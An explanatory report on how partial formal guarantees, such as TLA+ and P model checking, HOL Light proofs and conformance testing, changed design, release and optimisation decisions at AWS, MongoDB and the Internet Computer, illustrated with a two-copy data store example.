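# Partial formal guarantees that changed engineering decisions in complex software

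## What is a partial formal guarantee, and what counts as changing a decision?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system must do and for checking that it does so in every case. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Methods in Industry*, trace them to work in the 1960s by Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra on proving programs correct. Engineers now apply them to railway signalling, cloud storage, operating systems and hardware design. While a test shows what a system does on one input, a formal check covers every run that a mathematical description of the system permits, so it can establish that a certain kind of error never occurs.

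A partial formal guarantee is a formal result that covers only some properties, some components, some range of cases, or the design but not the code. Few teams prove a whole large system correct. Jackson and Wing (1996), in *Lightweight formal methods*, judged the cost prohibitive outside safety-critical work. More often, a team checks one design, component or property and leaves the rest to testing and review.

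Such work starts from two descriptions. A specification is a mathematically precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. A design model is a formal description of the system's design, much shorter than its code. Computer scientists usually just call it a "model", though that word now more often means a trained neural network, or AI model.

### A store with two copies

For example, a data store might run on two machines, a primary and a backup. When a customer sends a piece of data, the primary writes it to disk, sends a copy to the backup and, at some point, sends the customer an acknowledgement that the data is safe. The primary may crash at any moment. If it does, it never comes back, and everything on its disk becomes inaccessible. The backup never fails.

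Four yes/no values describe this store: whether the data is on the primary (P), whether it is on the backup (B), whether the customer has an acknowledgement (A), and whether the primary is running (R). They give 2⁴ = 16 possible states. The specification is that whenever the customer has an acknowledgement, a running machine holds the data. In symbols, A implies (B or (P and R)). Three of the 16 states violate it.

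The design model has a starting state and four possible steps. At the start, the primary is running and the other three values are "no". The primary can then write the data, copy it to the backup, acknowledge it, or crash. Two candidate designs differ only in when the primary may acknowledge the data. The first lets it acknowledge as soon as it has the data, which gives the customer a faster reply, while the second makes it wait until the backup has the data too.

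Following every possible step from the start gives the states each design can reach. Each row below stands for two states, one with the primary running and one after a crash.

| Data on primary | Data on backup | Acknowledged | Acknowledge at once | Wait for the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | reachable | reachable |
| yes | no | no | reachable | reachable |
| yes | yes | no | reachable | reachable |
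| yes | no | yes | reachable; data lost after a crash | not reachable |
| yes | yes | yes | reachable | reachable |

The first design reaches 10 of the 16 states, and one of them is bad. The shortest route to the bad state is write, acknowledge, crash. A run like this that breaks a property is called a counterexample. The second design reaches 8 states, none of them bad.

We can also show this without listing states. In the second design, the condition "if the write is acknowledged, the backup has the data" is an invariant, meaning it holds in every state the system can reach. It holds at the start because the primary has not yet acknowledged the write. No step removes data from the backup, so only the acknowledge step could break the condition, and the primary takes that step only when the backup has the data. The condition therefore always holds, and since the backup never fails, acknowledged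 data survives.

If the backup can fail, the second design can also lose data, through the sequence write, copy, acknowledge, crash, backup failure. The argument above would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the store, because it assumes that the backup never fails. A proof's assumptions are everything it relies on without proving, such as the correctness of the compiler and hardware and the fitness of the specification.

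Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and cannot by itself establish anything about the deployed machine. One of their examples is row-hammer, an attack that alters memory cells without writing to them. A proof that assumes a cell changes only when a program writes to it remains logically valid after such an attack, but it does not protect the machine. Murray and van Oorschot also report the usual case for accepting this limitation, which is that a guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions, so a reviewer can set aside much of the code and examine a shorter list. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is such a list for an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The specification needs the same scrutiny because, as the seL4 project warns, formal proofs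 "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

### Safety and liveness

The specification of the two-copy store is a safety property. Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, define safety properties as statements that something bad never happens, and liveness properties as statements that something good eventually does. "Every write eventually receives an acknowledgement" is a liveness property, and both designs fail it because the primary can crash after the write but before it replies.

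Safety alone can be easy to achieve. For example, a store never loses acknowledged data if it never acknowledges anything. Lamport gives a similar example in *Liveness*. An algorithm that never lets any process use a shared resource trivially satisfies the rule that two processes must never use the resource at the same time.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness properties. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences; a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. For a safety property, every sequence outside the set has a finite prefix that cannot be continued into a sequence in the set. For a liveness property, every finite sequence of states can be continued into a sequence in the set. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness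 property.

An engineer reading a log can find the moment a system broke a safety property, but no finite log can show that a reply will never come. Adding a deadline, as in "reply within two seconds", makes the requirement a safety property because the violation then happens at a definite moment. However, in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014) considered deadlines unrealistic as formal properties for services built on disks and networks that offer no timing guarantees.

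### What the main methods deliver

Model checking automates the search that produced the table. The tool takes a design model and a property, explores every reachable state, usually within stated size limits, and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who developed the method in the early 1980s, observe in *Model Checking* (2009) that some people use it only for the counterexamples. Its main limit is state explosion, since a system of *n* components with *m* states each may have *mⁿ* states. If the store handles ten separate writes instead of one, the first design goes from 10 reachable states to 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million. Researchers have found ways to represent very large sets of states compactly, but engineers still have to leave inessential detail out of their models.

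Deductive proof derives a property from axioms and rules of inference. Hoare proposed this method for programs in 1969, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. The invariant argument for the second design is a small, informal example of such a proof. This kind of argument can cover any number of writes because it does not enumerate states. In a refinement proof, the engineer shows that an abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed one, such as code. People usually build large proofs with a proof assistant, a program that automates routine steps and checks every deduction while a human supplies the difficult ideas. Proof is laborious, and Jackson and Wing wrote in 1996 that it usually cost about ten times as much as specification.

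A type system is a set of rules that a compiler enforces to exclude a whole class of errors from every program it accepts. In *Software Foundations*, Pierce and colleagues call type systems the best-established lightweight technique, since programmers can benefit from them without knowing the theory. Most types rule out generic mistakes, such as treating a number as a memory address, but a programmer can sometimes use types to enforce a design rule too. In the two-copy store, the acknowledgement function could require a receipt that only the code handling the backup's reply can create. The compiler would then reject any program that acknowledges without one.

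Sound static analysis examines code without running it and never misses an error of the kind it covers, though it may raise false alarms. Black and Walia (2020) give an example of a false alarm in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*. A program reads an integer *x*, tests that *x* is not zero and then divides 1776 by *x*. An analyser that records the possible values of *x* as a single range cannot exclude only zero, so it warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. In the evaluation the paper reports, one incorrect finding was enough to disqualify a tool, and Astrée and Frama-C both met the criteria. By checking their output, the evaluators also found thousands of mistakes in the test suite's list of known errors.

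Lightweight formal methods reduce the effort that all of these techniques take by using partial specifications, checked by automatic tools or generated tests, without a full proof. Jackson and Wing recommended being partial in four respects. The specification language should be less expressive so that tools can analyse it. The design model should cover only the details that merit the effort. The analysis need not be able to find proofs if it detects errors reliably. A large system will need several partial specifications, although engineers at the time had little idea how to combine them. For this report, Jackson and Wing's most useful advice is that nobody should begin a specification without knowing which risks it is meant to reduce and where it will prove inadequate.

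### Four ways to be partial

The check of the second design found 8 states and no bad ones, but it covered only one property. It did not show that customers receive replies, that the stored data is the data they sent, or that strangers cannot read it. Newcombe and colleagues list a design in which model checking missed a liveness bug because the engineers had not checked liveness. Black and Walia cite a scale of verification goals from the company Thales. It runs from Stone, which requires only that programmers write in the SPARK language, up to Platinum, a proof that software meets its complete formal specification.

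The check also covered only one component. The design model left out the disks, the network and the customer's own software, and included the backup only as a machine that never fails. Such narrowness can be deliberate. In *Micromodels of Software*, Jackson contrasts methods that give every part of a system the same attention, such as type checking, with tiny models of a design's trickiest aspects.

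The check is also limited by the size of the table, which describes only one write and one backup. It establishes nothing about two customers who change the same record at once, or about three machines that disagree over which of them is the primary. Engineers often argue that a small instance will reveal any error in a design. That is reasonable for many designs, but it remains an assumption unless a proof covers the general case.

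Finally, the result applies only to the design. A programmer might implement the second design with the acknowledgement one line too early, and the design check would not detect the mistake. When asked how they know that the code implements the verified design, Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we don't". They still defend the work, arguing that coding mistakes are very unlikely to compensate for a broken design. A refinement proof that reaches the code can close the gap between design and code. Conformance checking, which compares what running code does with what its specification allows, narrows the gap with less effort.

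### When a guarantee changes a decision

A team can complete a correct proof and still build what it would have built without it. This report therefore counts formal work as having changed a decision only if three conditions hold. First, the team had a real alternative, such as shipping another design, keeping another test or delaying the launch. Second, the choice is recorded in a paper, a standard, a code change or a participant's account. Third, that record cites the formal work as a reason for the choice.

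A successful check can change a decision, just as a counterexample can. It does so if engineers would otherwise have rejected the design as too dangerous, but not if they would have shipped it anyway. "Improved confidence", which Newcombe and colleagues report as the benefit for one data structure, counts only if somebody acted on it. The formal work need not have been the only reason for the decision, and nobody has to show that testing would have missed the same error. Participants often believe that it would have, and they may be right, but they are judging events that never happened.

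The decisions that meet the test fall into six kinds.

| Kind of decision | What it could mean for the two-copy store |
|---|---|
| Repair a design | The primary now waits for the backup before it acknowledges |
| Permit a riskier design | The team adopts a faster copying scheme after checking that the invariant still holds |
| Restructure for checking | Programmers move all acknowledgements into one small module that a tool can analyse |
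| Drop another check | The team cancels a crash test that the formal result makes redundant |
| Set a general rule | The company requires a checked design model for every new replication scheme |
| Block or allow a release | The launch waits until the counterexample is gone |

Several of these appear in Amazon's account of its use of TLA+, a specification language based on set theory and logic. Engineers repaired designs, made optimisations they "would not have dared" to make without checking them, and abandoned a plan to write their own brute-force checker. Executives began to encourage specifications for significant design changes. Murray and van Oorschot call restructuring a side effect of proof, meaning a change made to software so that it can be verified, and they caution that some side effects may harm security.

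The kinds of decision differ in what happens if the formal work is wrong. An engineer who receives a counterexample can replay it against the real design, and a spurious one wastes some time. Decisions to permit a riskier design, drop a test or approve a release rely on the absence of counterexamples, so customers can lose data if a false assumption goes unnoticed.

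## What did checking designs change at Amazon Web Services?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, includes S3, which stores files, DynamoDB, a database, and EBS, which provides virtual disks. Each service runs on many machines that exchange messages and sometimes fail, so events can happen in a huge number of orders, even for the same requests. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) puts the number at over 90,000 for three machines completing one round of Paxos, a standard protocol for agreeing on a value, even if no messages are lost. Testers can try only a small share of these, so since 2011 AWS engineers have also checked designs, at first with TLA+.

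### Writing down what needs to go right

In TLA+, a run is a sequence of states. An engineer lists the variables that make up a state, the starting values and every step the system can take. Part of the two-copy store, in the design where the primary waits for the backup, could look like this:

```
Acknowledge == running /\ onBackup /\ ~acked
               /\ acked' = TRUE
               /\ UNCHANGED <<onPrimary, onBackup, running>>

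Crash       == running
               /\ running' = FALSE
               /\ UNCHANGED <<onPrimary, onBackup, acked>>

NoLoss      == [](acked => (onBackup \/ (onPrimary /\ running)))
```

The symbols `/\`, `\/`, `~` and `=>` mean "and", "or", "not" and "implies". So the primary can acknowledge a write only if the primary is running, the backup has the data and the primary has not already acknowledged the write. Wayne (2026) explains the rest of the notation in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. A prime mark refers to a variable's value in the next state, `[]` means "always", and `<>`, which liveness properties need, means "eventually". Engineers who prefer something closer to ordinary code can write in PlusCal, which a tool translates into TLA+.

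In a TLA+ specification, a crash is a step like any other, and this is central to how AWS engineers work. Newcombe and colleagues describe the usual practice as designing for the case in which nothing fails and then asking "what might go wrong?". Engineers add protection against the failures they can think of, but almost always miss rare combinations. With TLA+, they first ask "what needs to go right?" and state the properties the design must have. Then they describe the design, its assumptions (for example, that a process keeps its local state unless it restarts) and every event that can occur in its environment, including network errors, disk errors, data-centre failures and actions by human operators. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, explores the combinations of these events.

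If the designer of the two-copy store worries about the backup, for instance, they only need to add a variable for whether the backup is running and a step in which it stops. TLC then returns a dangerous sequence of failures, so the designer doesn't have to guess one.

### The DynamoDB bug

Chris Newcombe, who introduced TLA+ at Amazon, at first struggled to interest colleagues because they had almost no spare time. One of them had a reason to try TLA+ in DynamoDB, a database Amazon launched in January 2012. DynamoDB copies customers' data across several data centres, and Amazon promises strong consistency, meaning that a read returns the latest completed write.

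Tim Rath had designed the parts of DynamoDB that copy data and recover from failures, and he had already checked them extensively. He ran the production code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. The system also went through long stress tests on real hardware under many workloads. Rath wrote detailed informal proofs of the design, which exposed several bugs in early versions.

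Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed design model in a couple of weeks. TLC ran on a cluster of ten machines, each with eight cores and 23 GB of memory. It found no fault in a small, complicated part of the algorithm. When Rath moved on to the broader fault-tolerant algorithm, TLC found a bug that could make DynamoDB lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps overlapped with other processing. The shortest run that showed the bug had 35 steps, compared with three for the equivalent run in the two-copy store.

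Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed this bug, and Rath is convinced that more of them would not have found it. Even such an unlikely sequence matters, according to Newcombe and colleagues, because AWS had already seen many combinations of events at least as complicated. According to Brooker, one-in-a-million errors occurred a few times a second at AWS in 2015 and now occur thousands of times a second.

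TLC later found two other serious bugs, in different algorithms. Rath fixed all three and checked the repaired designs. After the launch he extended the model to cover a new feature for moving data between data centres, and TLC found a bug in that feature's initial design. He said he would have used TLA+ from the start if he had known about it, because it took less time than his informal proofs and was more reliable.

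Newcombe and colleagues identify the flaw, the change and the reason for it, so their account is good evidence that the design was repaired. It is weaker evidence of how TLC compares with other methods, because Rath used TLC last. It could only find bugs the other methods had missed, and nobody knows how many of the earlier bugs it would have caught.

### The rest of the 2014 table

Newcombe and colleagues list six designs from four systems. The fourth system is an internal lock manager, which stops programs from using the same resource at the same time.

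| Design | Design model | Result of checking | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3: low-level network algorithm | 804 lines | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations | Design repaired, some changes rejected |
| S3: background redistribution of data | 645 lines | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix | Stronger fix |
| DynamoDB: replication and group membership | 939 lines | 3 bugs | Designs repaired |
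| EBS: volume management | 102 lines | 3 bugs | No details of the repairs |
| Lock manager: lock-free data structure | 223 lines | No bugs found, one liveness bug missed | "Improved confidence" |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines | 1 bug | Design repaired, optimisation checked |

Together that is about 3,000 lines and ten bugs, not counting the ones in proposed changes.

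The S3 network algorithm came with many large, complicated diagrams. Fan Zhang wrote two versions of the design model over a couple of weeks, found two bugs and verified the fixes. She then used the model to try out new features and optimisations, and TLC quickly showed that some would have introduced bugs. A design model can remain useful long after the first check, because the engineers who maintain a running service repeatedly have to decide whether a change is safe.

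Bogdan Munteanu's case, which matches the table's entry for background redistribution, shows more clearly what a team would have done without the check. His colleagues already knew about the bug, which several reviews had missed and which surfaced only after months of testing. They had designed and reviewed a fix. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modeling the design, and TLC then reproduced the bug in a few seconds. When he added the fix to the model, the same problem still occurred through a different sequence of steps. The team proposed a stronger fix, which passed the check.

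Newcombe and his co-authors republished their account in 2015 as *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. One of its headline points was that formal methods find design bugs that "cannot be found through any other technique we know of". That claim goes further than Munteanu's case supports, since testing did find his bug, although it took months. TLC was faster, and it also rejected a fix that reviewers had accepted.

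The people who wrote these reports had done the work themselves and wanted colleagues to adopt it. They published none of the design models in the table, so outsiders cannot repeat the checks, and they did not compare similar teams with and without TLA+. Later accounts add little independent evidence, because Marc Brooker, one of the 2014 authors, wrote or co-wrote most of them, and the others mostly come from AWS or Amazon too. There are some signs of candour in the reports, such as the mention of the missed liveness bug. In one informal replication, Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff separately wrote very different design models of the same algorithm, and both found the same bug.

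### Why AWS added P

Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers at every level could learn TLA+ from scratch and get useful results in two to three weeks. But several of those early users had taught themselves or asked for help. Brooker and Desai (2025) acknowledge in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled once AWS tried to spread the method. They attribute this to TLA+ looking more like mathematics than like the languages most programmers know.

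AWS therefore turned to P, a language for describing a design as state machines that send each other messages. According to P's *Case Studies*, the language began at Microsoft, where engineers used it for the USB 3.0 drivers in Windows 8, and AWS has developed it since 2019.

In P, the primary and the backup in the two-copy store would each be a machine. The primary starts in a state where it waits for a write. When one arrives, it saves the data, sends a copy to the backup and moves to a state where it waits for confirmation. It sends the acknowledgement only after the backup confirms. The checker explores different orders in which messages can arrive and machines can fail. Engineers who build services from components that exchange messages already think about those components in roughly this way.

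Teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora and other services have used P. In one smaller case, engineers modelled the protocol that sends software updates to internet-connected devices and found three bugs in the model, which suggested possible problems in the code. Another tool, PObserve, compares the logs of running services with a P description.

TLA+ also remained in use. In *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, Brooker (2024) names Aurora, DynamoDB, EBS and the computing service Lambda among its users. He also quotes his suggestion in an earlier paper that TLA+ was "perhaps" most useful as very precise documentation.

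### Designs that engineers would not otherwise have risked

Until December 2020, S3 could occasionally return an old version of a file after a customer had replaced it. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (All Things Distributed, 2021), by Amazon's Werner Vogels, traces this to the cache that held information about each file, where a write could pass through one part while a read went to another. Some customers built their own tracking systems to catch these cases.

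The S3 team decided against bypassing the cache and sending every request to the permanent store behind it, because that would have made S3 slower. They also ruled out designs that cost more or covered only some files. Their design keeps the cache and adds a "witness", a component that is notified every time a file changes. Before the cache answers a read, it checks with the witness whether its entry is stale. If so, it discards the entry and goes to the permanent store. The witness holds only a little information, in memory, so it is fast, and it is easy to replace if it fails.

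However, this design has to stay correct when many customers read, write and delete the same file at once. The team wrote deductive proofs of the algorithm, checked design models, ran integration tests and extended the model checking to runnable code. This took more work than the implementation. Brooker and Desai add that using P removed several design bugs early and let the team "deliver risky optimizations with confidence".

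The S3 case is, with some qualification, an example of checking that allowed a riskier design. The simpler alternative is well documented, but the team rejected it for performance reasons, not because of a tool's results. Checking made the team willing to ship the more complicated design, though neither account claims that they would have abandoned that design without it.

The evidence that S3's release schedule changed is more direct, though it also rests on one company account. In *An unexpected discovery*, Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, describes a bug in the S3 index, the part that looks up files. S3 recovered from the resulting errors automatically, but engineers could not find the cause until they wrote a formal specification of the system. They also proved that no other bugs of that type remained. Cook reports that the work gave them the confidence to ship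 improvements every one to two months. They had previously shipped three or four times a year because each change needed such extensive testing.

When a transaction in Aurora, Amazon's relational database, changes data on several machines, the customer waits while those machines exchange messages to agree that it is final. Engineers modelled one of Aurora's commit protocols in P and TLA+ and saw a way to cut this exchange from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property. A round trip is a message and its reply, so the change would remove one of four message delays, or a quarter of the time spent waiting on the network. Brooker and Desai call it an "opportunity" and do not say whether AWS put it into production.

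### Faster RSA, with a proof

Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* describes how AWS sped up RSA signatures on Graviton2, a processor that Amazon designed. RSA, which encrypts data and signs messages, requires many multiplications of very large numbers. Graviton2 can do about ten additions of 64-bit numbers for every multiplication, so the team looked for ways to replace multiplications with additions. Checking the design would not have been enough for this work, because the improvements were in the machine code.

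One was Karatsuba's algorithm. Split two large numbers into halves, *x*₁ and *x*₀ for one and *y*₁ and *y*₀ for the other. The usual way of multiplying them takes four smaller multiplications: *x*₁*y*₁, *x*₀*y*₀, *x*₁*y*₀ and *x*₀*y*₁. But the calculation only needs the sum of the last two, and

*x*₁*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ = (*x*₁ + *x*₀)(*y*₁ + *y*₀) − *x*₁*y*₁ − *x*₀*y*₀.

Three multiplications are therefore enough, though this method needs some extra additions and subtractions. The team also moved part of the work to the chip's vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Throughput rose from 299 to 541 signatures a second with 2,048-bit keys (a gain of 81%), from 95 to 127 with 3,072-bit keys (33.5%) and from 42 to 81 with 4,096-bit keys (94%).

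Code like this is hard to review, and a mistake could be disastrous. The team used HOL Light, a proof assistant, to show that each function meets its specification. For a function that multiplies two 256-bit numbers in memory, *a* and *b*, the specification requires that the function write *a* × *b* to the output area and change nothing else except registers it is allowed to use. The proof covers every possible input, but it assumes that the chip matches its formal description. It also doesn't cover whether an attacker could learn secrets by timing the code, which the engineers guard against with coding rules and simpler checks.

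AWS adopted the proved code in its cryptographic library. Cook says that before AWS began using automated reasoning, such optimisations often needed months of review.

The team also made an even faster version using SLOTHY, a tool that automatically rearranges instructions. It brought speed gains of 95–120% for 2,048- and 4,096-bit keys and 46% for 3,072-bit keys. The team said they left this version out of the library because they had found it hard to verify.

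### Why speed counts as much as bugs

Brooker and Desai say the two main advantages of TLA+ at AWS are finding subtle bugs early and understanding systems well enough to optimise them aggressively. Optimisation matters because it can save money and energy as well as time. For example, cloud processors spend a large share of their time on cryptography, so faster RSA code can bring all three savings.

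They offer two explanations for why formal work leads to faster systems. Writing a protocol down precisely forces engineers to think about why it works, which can reveal unnecessary steps. Engineers of distributed systems are also cautious by nature, and being able to check a bold idea lets them pursue it. Similarly, when Newcombe modelled a colleague's replication system, he came to understand it well enough to propose a change that radically reduced the delay on writes.

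I find this a convincing explanation of why AWS kept investing, but Brooker and Desai go too far when they write that engineers can be bolder "without increasing risk". A team that removes a lock or a message because a check passed is relying on that check to have missed nothing, yet TLC takes little compute only for small configurations, such as three machines, as Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) points out.

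### Slowdowns that the design models did not capture

Newcombe and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to model one kind of failure. Suppose that a server can handle 100 requests a second and customers send 60. If a request gets no reply within a second, the customer's software sends it again, up to two more times. If the server pauses briefly, a backlog builds up and every request times out, so the server receives 180 requests a second. It spends its time on requests that customers have already given up on, newer ones time out as well, and the overload continues after the pause ends. New requests would have to fall below about 33 a second before the server could catch up.

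The service is down for customers, even though no machine has lost data or broken a rule of the protocol and the server is still making progress. Engineers now call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock leaves a system in a bad state that it can't recover from without intervention. Brooker and Desai rank such failures among the most important causes of downtime in cloud systems. They also note that engineers still commonly recommend retrying a fixed number of times after a timeout.

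Brooker (2022), in *Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems*, lists other questions that checking safety and liveness properties doesn't answer: how long customers will wait, what the service will cost to run, and how it behaves under overload. AWS engineers have increasingly used simulation to answer them. A discrete-event simulator steps through arrivals, replies and timeouts one by one, using assumptions about how often each happens. Engineers can sometimes reuse a TLA+ or P design model for this by attaching probabilities to its steps. The simulation produces an estimate, such as the share of requests that will take longer than a second. The estimate's accuracy depends on the input figures, and because it covers only a sample of runs, it cannot rule anything out the way a completed model check can.

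*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable to this kind of overload. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group, sets out a mathematical foundation for analysing these failures. So the gap that Newcombe and colleagues described in 2014 has narrowed, but Brooker and Desai still considered the tools early-stage and stability modelling resource-intensive.

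### What AI models have changed in 2026

For most of this period, a shortage of skilled people limited the use of formal methods. Cook said in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026) that very few people could state a property rigorously, decide what to leave unproved and use the tools. AI models are now taking over much of this work. According to Metadata, the best AI model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest targets in a new benchmark. These targets come from TLA+ descriptions of real systems and protocols. Until recently, almost all TLA+ users ran the model checker instead of writing proofs.

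AWS's Project C2 combines AI models with automated reasoning to look for bugs directly in code. By November 2026 it had found over 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, and AWS was also applying it to Aurora, DynamoDB and EBS.

*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes in more detail how the work has changed. Brooker built a small program that lets one client at a time hold a lock for a limited period. The program took about three hours of his time and a day of work by Kiro, an AI coding agent. The model checker explored 10,198,126 states for a case with two clients. A separate proof established the main safety property, that no two clients can both hold a lock they consider valid, for cases of any size. Rath, by contrast, had needed a couple of weeks to learn TLA+ and write his design model, and he stopped at model checking.

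Brooker built the program mainly as an example, and so far he only expects its bug rate to be low. But he did not read or review any of the implementation and relied instead on the specification, proofs and tests, a decision few engineers would have made in 2014.

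## How is a specification kept true of code that keeps changing?

When engineers check a design and then change the code, the check may no longer apply to what they ship. In *Yet more code conformance checking*, an engineer on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, describes using TLA+ to find a bug in the platform's Bitcoin token that could have cost millions if exploited. The team fixed the bug, and the corrected design model passed its check. A couple of weeks later, someone adding a new feature accidentally put a variation of the bug back into the code. A manual security review caught it at the last minute.

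The engineer then added conformance checking to the tests. Test builds now log each state change, and a tool checks whether the TLA+ description allows it. AWS, MongoDB and Microsoft have tried several other ways of keeping code consistent with a specification, with mixed results.

### ShardStore: comparing a program with a simpler one

ShardStore is a program that stores data on S3's hard disks. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how AWS checked it during a gradual rollout, when it already held hundreds of petabytes of customers' data. Engineers were constantly changing its 44,048 lines of Rust. Bornholt and colleagues considered a full proof impractical for such a system and wanted checks that ordinary engineers could maintain.

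ShardStore's reference models are small working programs that do the same job as parts of ShardStore, as simply as possible. For example, the index, which records where each piece of data is, uses a complicated structure spread across memory and disk, but its reference model is an ordinary hash table. The models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the code they describe.

Ideally, ShardStore and its reference model would hold the same data after every request. But a crash can destroy recent writes that the reference model still has, and simultaneous requests may be half-finished when the two are compared, so the team split this property into three.

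| Situation | What must hold | How the team checks it | Issues stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, no crashes | Both programs hold the same data | Property-based testing | 5 |
| One request at a time, with crashes | Data that ShardStore reported as permanent is still readable | Property-based testing with simulated crashes | 5 |
| Simultaneous requests, no crashes | The results could have come from handling the requests one at a time | Stateless model checking | 6 |

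In property-based testing, a programmer states a property and a tool generates inputs to test it. Here the tool generates random sequences of reads, writes, clean-up tasks and restarts, applies each step to both programs and compares the results. The team adjusts the odds a little, for instance by making reads favour keys that an earlier step has written, since otherwise almost every read would find nothing. AWS runs tens of millions of sequences before each deployment. When one fails, the tool tries to shorten it, and it cut one sequence from 61 operations to 6.

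To check crash behavior, the tests use ShardStore's own reports of which writes are permanently on disk. After a simulated crash, every write that ShardStore reported as permanent must still be there. After a normal shutdown, ShardStore must report every write as permanent. Without this rule, a program that never reported any write as permanent would pass.

One crash bug shows how unlikely the failing cases can be. ShardStore puts the same random identifier at both ends of each chunk of data, and starts each chunk with two fixed bytes. In the failing run, the last bytes of a chunk had spilled onto the next disk page, and a crash destroyed them. ShardStore then wrote a new chunk there. By chance, the new chunk's two opening bytes matched the missing ones, so the damaged chunk looked complete. The clean-up task skipped the new chunk and discarded it, even though ShardStore had reported it as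 permanent. The developer planning the change found this problem before submitting the code for review.

Stateless model checking runs the real code repeatedly, switching between its threads at different points. A tool called Loom tries every order of events, but only for small pieces of code. Some ShardStore tests have over a million steps, so AWS built another tool, Shuttle, which samples orders at random. Loom found a case in which one thread wrote a chunk and the clean-up thread deleted it as unused before the first thread could record the chunk's location. The developers changed the code to lock that area of the disk until the location is recorded.

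All 16 issues reached the automated tests that code must pass before release, where the checks blocked them. Two were mistakes in the reference models, and the other 14 were faults in ShardStore itself. When engineers saw the bugs that the checks had found in the first component, they encouraged the formal-methods team to make the checks block releases. Reviewers also now routinely ask whether new concurrent code needs a model-checking test. These decisions are well documented, although the account comes from the people who did the work.

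Two specialists worked full-time on the checks for nine months, and a third joined them for three months. The ShardStore engineers, who had no background in formal methods, then took over most of the work. By 2021, non-specialists had made the last edit to 18% of the lines in the test code. A third of the engineers had written models or checks of their own, according to slides from a later talk, *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*.

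Writing the reference models in Rust helped keep them up to date. The specialists had first used modelling languages they already knew, and switched to Rust after discussing long-term maintenance with the team. Engineers use the reference models in unit tests as stand-ins for the real components. If they change the code and forget to update the reference model, the build breaks.

Sometimes an existing system can serve as the reference. Brooker and Desai report that when AWS developed a version of Aurora that divides a database among several machines, AWS generated random queries and compared the new version's results with those of the undivided version.

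### MongoDB's two attempts

Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, tried two ways of comparing MongoDB's database software with TLA+ specifications. The first generates tests from the specification and checks whether the code passes them. The second logs what the code does and checks whether the specification allows it. If *S* is the set of runs that the specification allows and *C* is the set of runs that the code can produce, the code conforms to the specification when *C* ⊆ *S*. The first method searches for runs in *S* that are missing from *C*, and the second searches for runs in *C* that are missing from *S*.

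Max Hirschhorn generated tests for a product that let mobile apps change data offline and synchronise it later. Suppose two people start with the list 1, 2, 3. One changes the third item to 4, while the other deletes the second. Both should end up with 1, 4, so the software has to recognise that the third item has become the second. MongoDB had originally used the same C++ code for this on phones and on its server, but it had rewritten the server in Go, and the two versions had to resolve every conflict identically.

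Hirschhorn translated the most complicated rules, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+ by hand. TLC crashed on a case where one user swapped two items and another moved one. The cause was an endless loop in the rules themselves, and the C++ code had the same bug, which extensive randomised testing had missed. The bug was the deciding factor when MongoDB chose to leave the swap operation out of the new server and phase it out of the old one.

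He then had TLC list every case in which three users each make one change to a three-item list, and turned these into 4,913 tests. The C++ code passed them all. The tests exercised all 86 branches of the relevant code, compared with 18 for the handwritten tests and 79 for a random-input tool after about 8 million runs. The whole project took one engineer four weeks. The generated tests gave MongoDB good evidence that the code matched the specification, but the decision to drop the swap operation came from model checking.

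Jesse Davis and Judah Schvimer tried log checking on MongoDB's main database server. It usually runs on three machines, with one acting as leader, and a write counts as committed once most of them have it. Davis and Schvimer chose a 345-line specification of how the machines learn which writes are committed. They hoped eventually to check logs from all their tests against all their specifications whenever the code changed.

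The first obstacle was recording the server's state. Each machine runs many threads that lock different parts of the data, so it was hard to capture all the relevant values at a single moment. This took about a month. The second obstacle was that MongoDB's engineers had simplified the specification to make it readable. For example, it allowed only one leader at a time, but the real system can briefly have two. Davis and Schvimer tried to edit such differences out of the logs, but worried that this might hide real bugs.

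In one randomised test, the log violated the specification after four steps, which left more than 2,600 later steps unchecked. The cause was a flaw in the server, which counted copies on machines that were still joining the group. MongoDB already knew about the flaw and had scheduled a fix, so Davis and Schvimer changed the test to avoid it. They also made the specification more realistic, which increased TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

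After ten weeks, they had checked logs from only five of the 423 handwritten tests and one randomised test. One of the five had passed. They estimated that each further specification would take nearly as much work as the first, so they abandoned the project.

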